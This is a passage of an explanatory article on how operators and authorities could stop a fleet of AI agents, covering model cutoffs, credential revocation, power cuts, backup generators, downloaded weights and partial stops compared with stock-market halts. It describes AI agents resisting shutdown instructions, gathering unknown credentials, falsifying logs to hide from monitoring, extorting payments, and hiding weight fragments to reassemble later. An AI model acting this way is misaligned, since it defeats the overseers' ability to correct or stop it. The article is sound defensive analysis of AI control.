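None of these people were deciding whether to stop a fleet of agents. A company's responders can study the records of earlier alarms, which drivers can't, but a needless stop is also far more disruptive than moving over for an ambulance that never comes. The evidence makes it plausible that false alarms would make responders somewhat more hesitant later, but it doesn't show how much. Honesty about mistakes may help, since openness from the agencies that issue warnings can reduce skepticism and build trust, according to UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023).

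### How a command can miss some agents

There are several ways to stop a fleet, and each can leave something running. President Trump, however, has said that people will have "a little gear" for stopping a robot they don't like, according to Axios.

| Measure | Who can take it | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cut access to the model | The model's developer | Agents that switch to another model, and downloaded weights |
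| Revoke credentials | The operator and the services its agents use | Credentials that nobody knows the agents have |
| End processes | Whoever controls the servers | Copies on other servers, and programs that restart automatically |
| Cut network connections | The data center and internet companies | Work inside the building, and any connection they overlook |
| Cut power | The utility or grid operator | Sites with their own power, and copies elsewhere |

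A developer can usually cut off access to its model quickly, and an agent can't work out its next step without a model. But the surrounding software keeps running, along with any small programs the agent has started. The surrounding software may also switch to another company's model when the first one stops responding, which is a sensible precaution against outages.

The new model then takes over the old one's task, instructions and notes. This is fine if the fault was in the first model's weights, but if an attacker had planted a false instruction in the notes, the new model might follow it too. An operator therefore has to work out whether the danger comes from the model or its task before letting a fallback take over, and needs a way to turn off automatic switching. The first model's developer can't do this, because the requests now go to another company.

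Revoking an agent's credentials stops it from using its tools, though it can still think. This works only for credentials that people know about, and agents have obtained others during tests. Ending the agent's processes also stops the software around it, but the operator needs a complete list of the machines involved. The operator also has to turn off automatic restarts first, because programs that manage servers often treat a stopped process as a crash and restart it.

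Combining measures helps if they miss different agents, but two measures that rely on the same incomplete list will both miss the agents left off it. OpenAI reported in July that it had shut down its whole family of research models, then found another version six days later. An operator should check for activity after a stop and practice stopping the fleet before an emergency.

### Pulling the plug

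*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper published by Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concluded that US authorities could not count on cutting the power quickly. Cutting the power looks like the most certain method, because no program can run without electricity, but the paper treats it as the last of six steps because it is the least precise and most costly. The earlier steps are monitoring, voluntary cutoffs of networks and credentials, shutdown by the developer, shutdown by the data center's operator, and forced disconnection from the internet.

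The scenario begins with a developer that licenses its model's weights to a medium-sized company. The company adapts the model for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented data center space. The license limits what the company may build and sell, but it gives the developer no way to switch the agent off. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials for itself under the company's account, so nobody has a complete list of its access. It also extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and sends the company false logs, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

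Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose a danger well short of a threat to civilization. In a worse emergency, officials might ignore the legal obstacles, but in a moderate one they would have to follow the law while the agent kept working.

The paper identifies five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty finding where the agent is running, backup power that keeps the site going, and legal and institutional uncertainty. The legal problem arises because the rules for the power grid weren't written for an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) adds that they weren't written for a computing facility harming people thousands of miles away. Authorities might eventually get a court order, but the agent could copy itself elsewhere while they waited.

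Forcing internet companies to disconnect the site has a similar problem. Officials would have to reach every company that provides a connection, because a single missed connection might let the agent carry on. The legal powers they would use are untested, unsuited to the purpose or both.

The law matters mainly if the companies won't act voluntarily. In June, Anthropic disabled two models for every customer on the evening it received a government order. In the Brown scenario, the data center's operator could turn off the rented machines if it knew about the agent and was willing to act. Most stops would therefore not require cutting power from the grid. The German broadcaster DW points out that the AI Kill Switch Act would also rely on companies' own technical controls instead of a physical switch.

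Relying on companies is riskier if the agent works against them. Colgan and colleagues list four reasons the earlier steps might fail: the developer won't act, the developer can't act, the agent has taken over the controls, or people can't agree in time that the situation is serious enough. A capable agent could cause all four by deceiving or threatening people and falsifying what they see, so even if a company had a separate safeguard against each, they might all fail because of the agent.

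### Power that doesn't come from the grid

Data centers have backup power so that a grid failure won't stop them. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* describes a substation fire in Loudoun County, Virginia, in the summer of 2025. Data centers there used backup power for several days, according to the state's environment agency.

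In July 2026 the US Energy Department relied on this ability when it told East Coast data centers to use their backup generators during a heatwave, to free up grid power for home air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). The same generators would keep a dangerous fleet running after the utility disconnected it.

Some data centers don't depend on the grid, so a utility has no connection to cut. *Buying Time, Burning Gas* (Fowlie, 2026) cites an estimate that about 2 gigawatts of off-grid generation already powers US data centers and that companies have announced or planned another 90, though many of those projects may never be built. Even turning off a site's main power supply may not be enough. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) describes a small off-grid site in Virginia that ran on diesel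 generators when its gas turbines failed for 24 hours.

Someone could go to the site and turn off the generators as well, or stop fuel deliveries and wait for the fuel to run out. Both would take time, and turning off the generators would require access to the building. Cutting the power would also stop other customers' work there and could disrupt power elsewhere. When one data center disconnected from PJM, a 13-state grid, power flickered in homes from Washington to Chicago, according to 404 Media.

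### Copies that no single switch reaches

A developer's switch works because agents must send requests to servers that the developer controls or can cut off. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it without sending any requests to the developer. The developer can remove the weights from its website and withdraw permission to use them, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. If 5,000 organizations have downloaded a model and 99 percent of them obey a recall, 50 are still running it, and the developer may not know which ones.

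Finding those copies could be difficult. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so more sites, including smaller ones, could run a model than could have trained it. Some will be in other countries, where a US order has no force. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that cutting power is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can find it and order a shutdown.

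Gruetzemacher imagines an extreme case in which an AI system splits its weights among many people's home devices and leaves behind a program that monitors the news. When the program finds signs that officials are relaxing their restrictions, it puts the system back together. The system would first need access to many devices, and the reassembled copy might run very slowly. But the example shows why officials should look for dormant copies before they restore a network.

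A hardware switch would also reach agents running from downloaded weights. Mark Nitzberg suggested that data-center chips require a keep-alive message to keep running, whoever's model is on them. Gruetzemacher proposes a similar requirement for robots. Neither would affect older machines that don't need the message, so many copies could run on those for years.

### Why a stop should not need the agent's cooperation

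*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes tests in which some current models kept working despite instructions to allow a shutdown, although clearer instructions made this much rarer. In a large fleet, even a low refusal rate would leave many agents running.

A fault that makes an agent dangerous could also make it less willing to stop, so obedience during ordinary tests is weak evidence about obedience in an emergency. An agent without such a fault might also fail to stop. It may be waiting for a long calculation and not read the message for an hour, or it may suspect that the message is a trick, like the hidden halt messages that Biyani and colleagues tested.

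An operator should therefore be able to use systems that the agents can't change to end their processes and revoke their access. Cooperation still helps the agents stop tidily. Suppose 1,000 purchasing agents receive a message to finish their current payment and halt within 60 seconds. If 970 do so, the operator ends the other 30 by force and needs to check only those 30 for half-finished payments.

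### When a partial stop is worse than either extreme

If agents work separately, stopping half of them usually has an effect between that of stopping all and that of stopping none. This may not be true when they depend on one another. Two bad days in the US stock market show what can happen when only part of a connected system stops.

On May 6, 2010, share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, heavy selling began in a futures contract tied to the S&P 500 share index. At about 2:45 p.m., the exchange's automatic safeguard halted trading in that contract for five seconds. Prices stabilized when trading resumed and soon began to recover.

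Individual shares had no such common pause. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had systems that automatically paused their trading when prices moved too far, and each firm then decided for itself whether to return. Some stayed out while sell orders kept arriving. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 percent away from those moments earlier, some at a penny a share. The exchanges later canceled these trades.

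The exchanges' own rules differed too. In a preliminary report, the two agencies' staff asked whether the trouble had grown because trading slowed at one exchange and continued normally at others. The final report put more weight on the firms that withdrew, noting that one firm's pause may do little harm but that a crisis can develop if many withdraw at the same time.

Regulators responded with rules that paused trading in a fast-moving share on every US exchange at once. This prevented one exchange from stopping without the others, but a single share could still stop while other shares kept trading. On August 24, 2015, the market opened sharply lower. *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015*, an SEC staff research note, counted 1,278 trading halts in 471 shares and exchange-traded products, nearly three for each. Most exchange-traded products are funds that hold many shares and trade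 like a single share.

A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. They can't do this safely if they don't know what the shares are worth or when they will be able to trade them. That morning, some shares opened late and others were halted, and the prices of some funds fell much further than those of the shares they held. Falling prices had triggered the halts, but the halts may then have made it harder for traders to correct the funds' prices. The whole stock market was not halted on either day, so the two cases can't show whether that would have worked better.

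The danger of stopping only the part of a system that checks another part also applies to agents. Suppose a company has some agents that place 10,000 orders a day and others that check them. If 2 percent of the orders are wrong and the checkers catch 95 percent of those, ten bad orders a day get through. Then a suspicious file triggers the safeguard in every checker, stopping them all, but the agents that place orders keep running. Now 200 bad orders a day get through, compared with ten if no agents had stopped and none if all of them had.

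The company can prevent this by requiring a checker to approve each order before it goes out, so that orders stop when the checkers do. An operator stopping part of a fleet should stop whole groups of agents that depend on one another, and restart the checkers first. Otherwise the company may repeat the pattern of May 2010, when many buyers had paused and the sellers had not.
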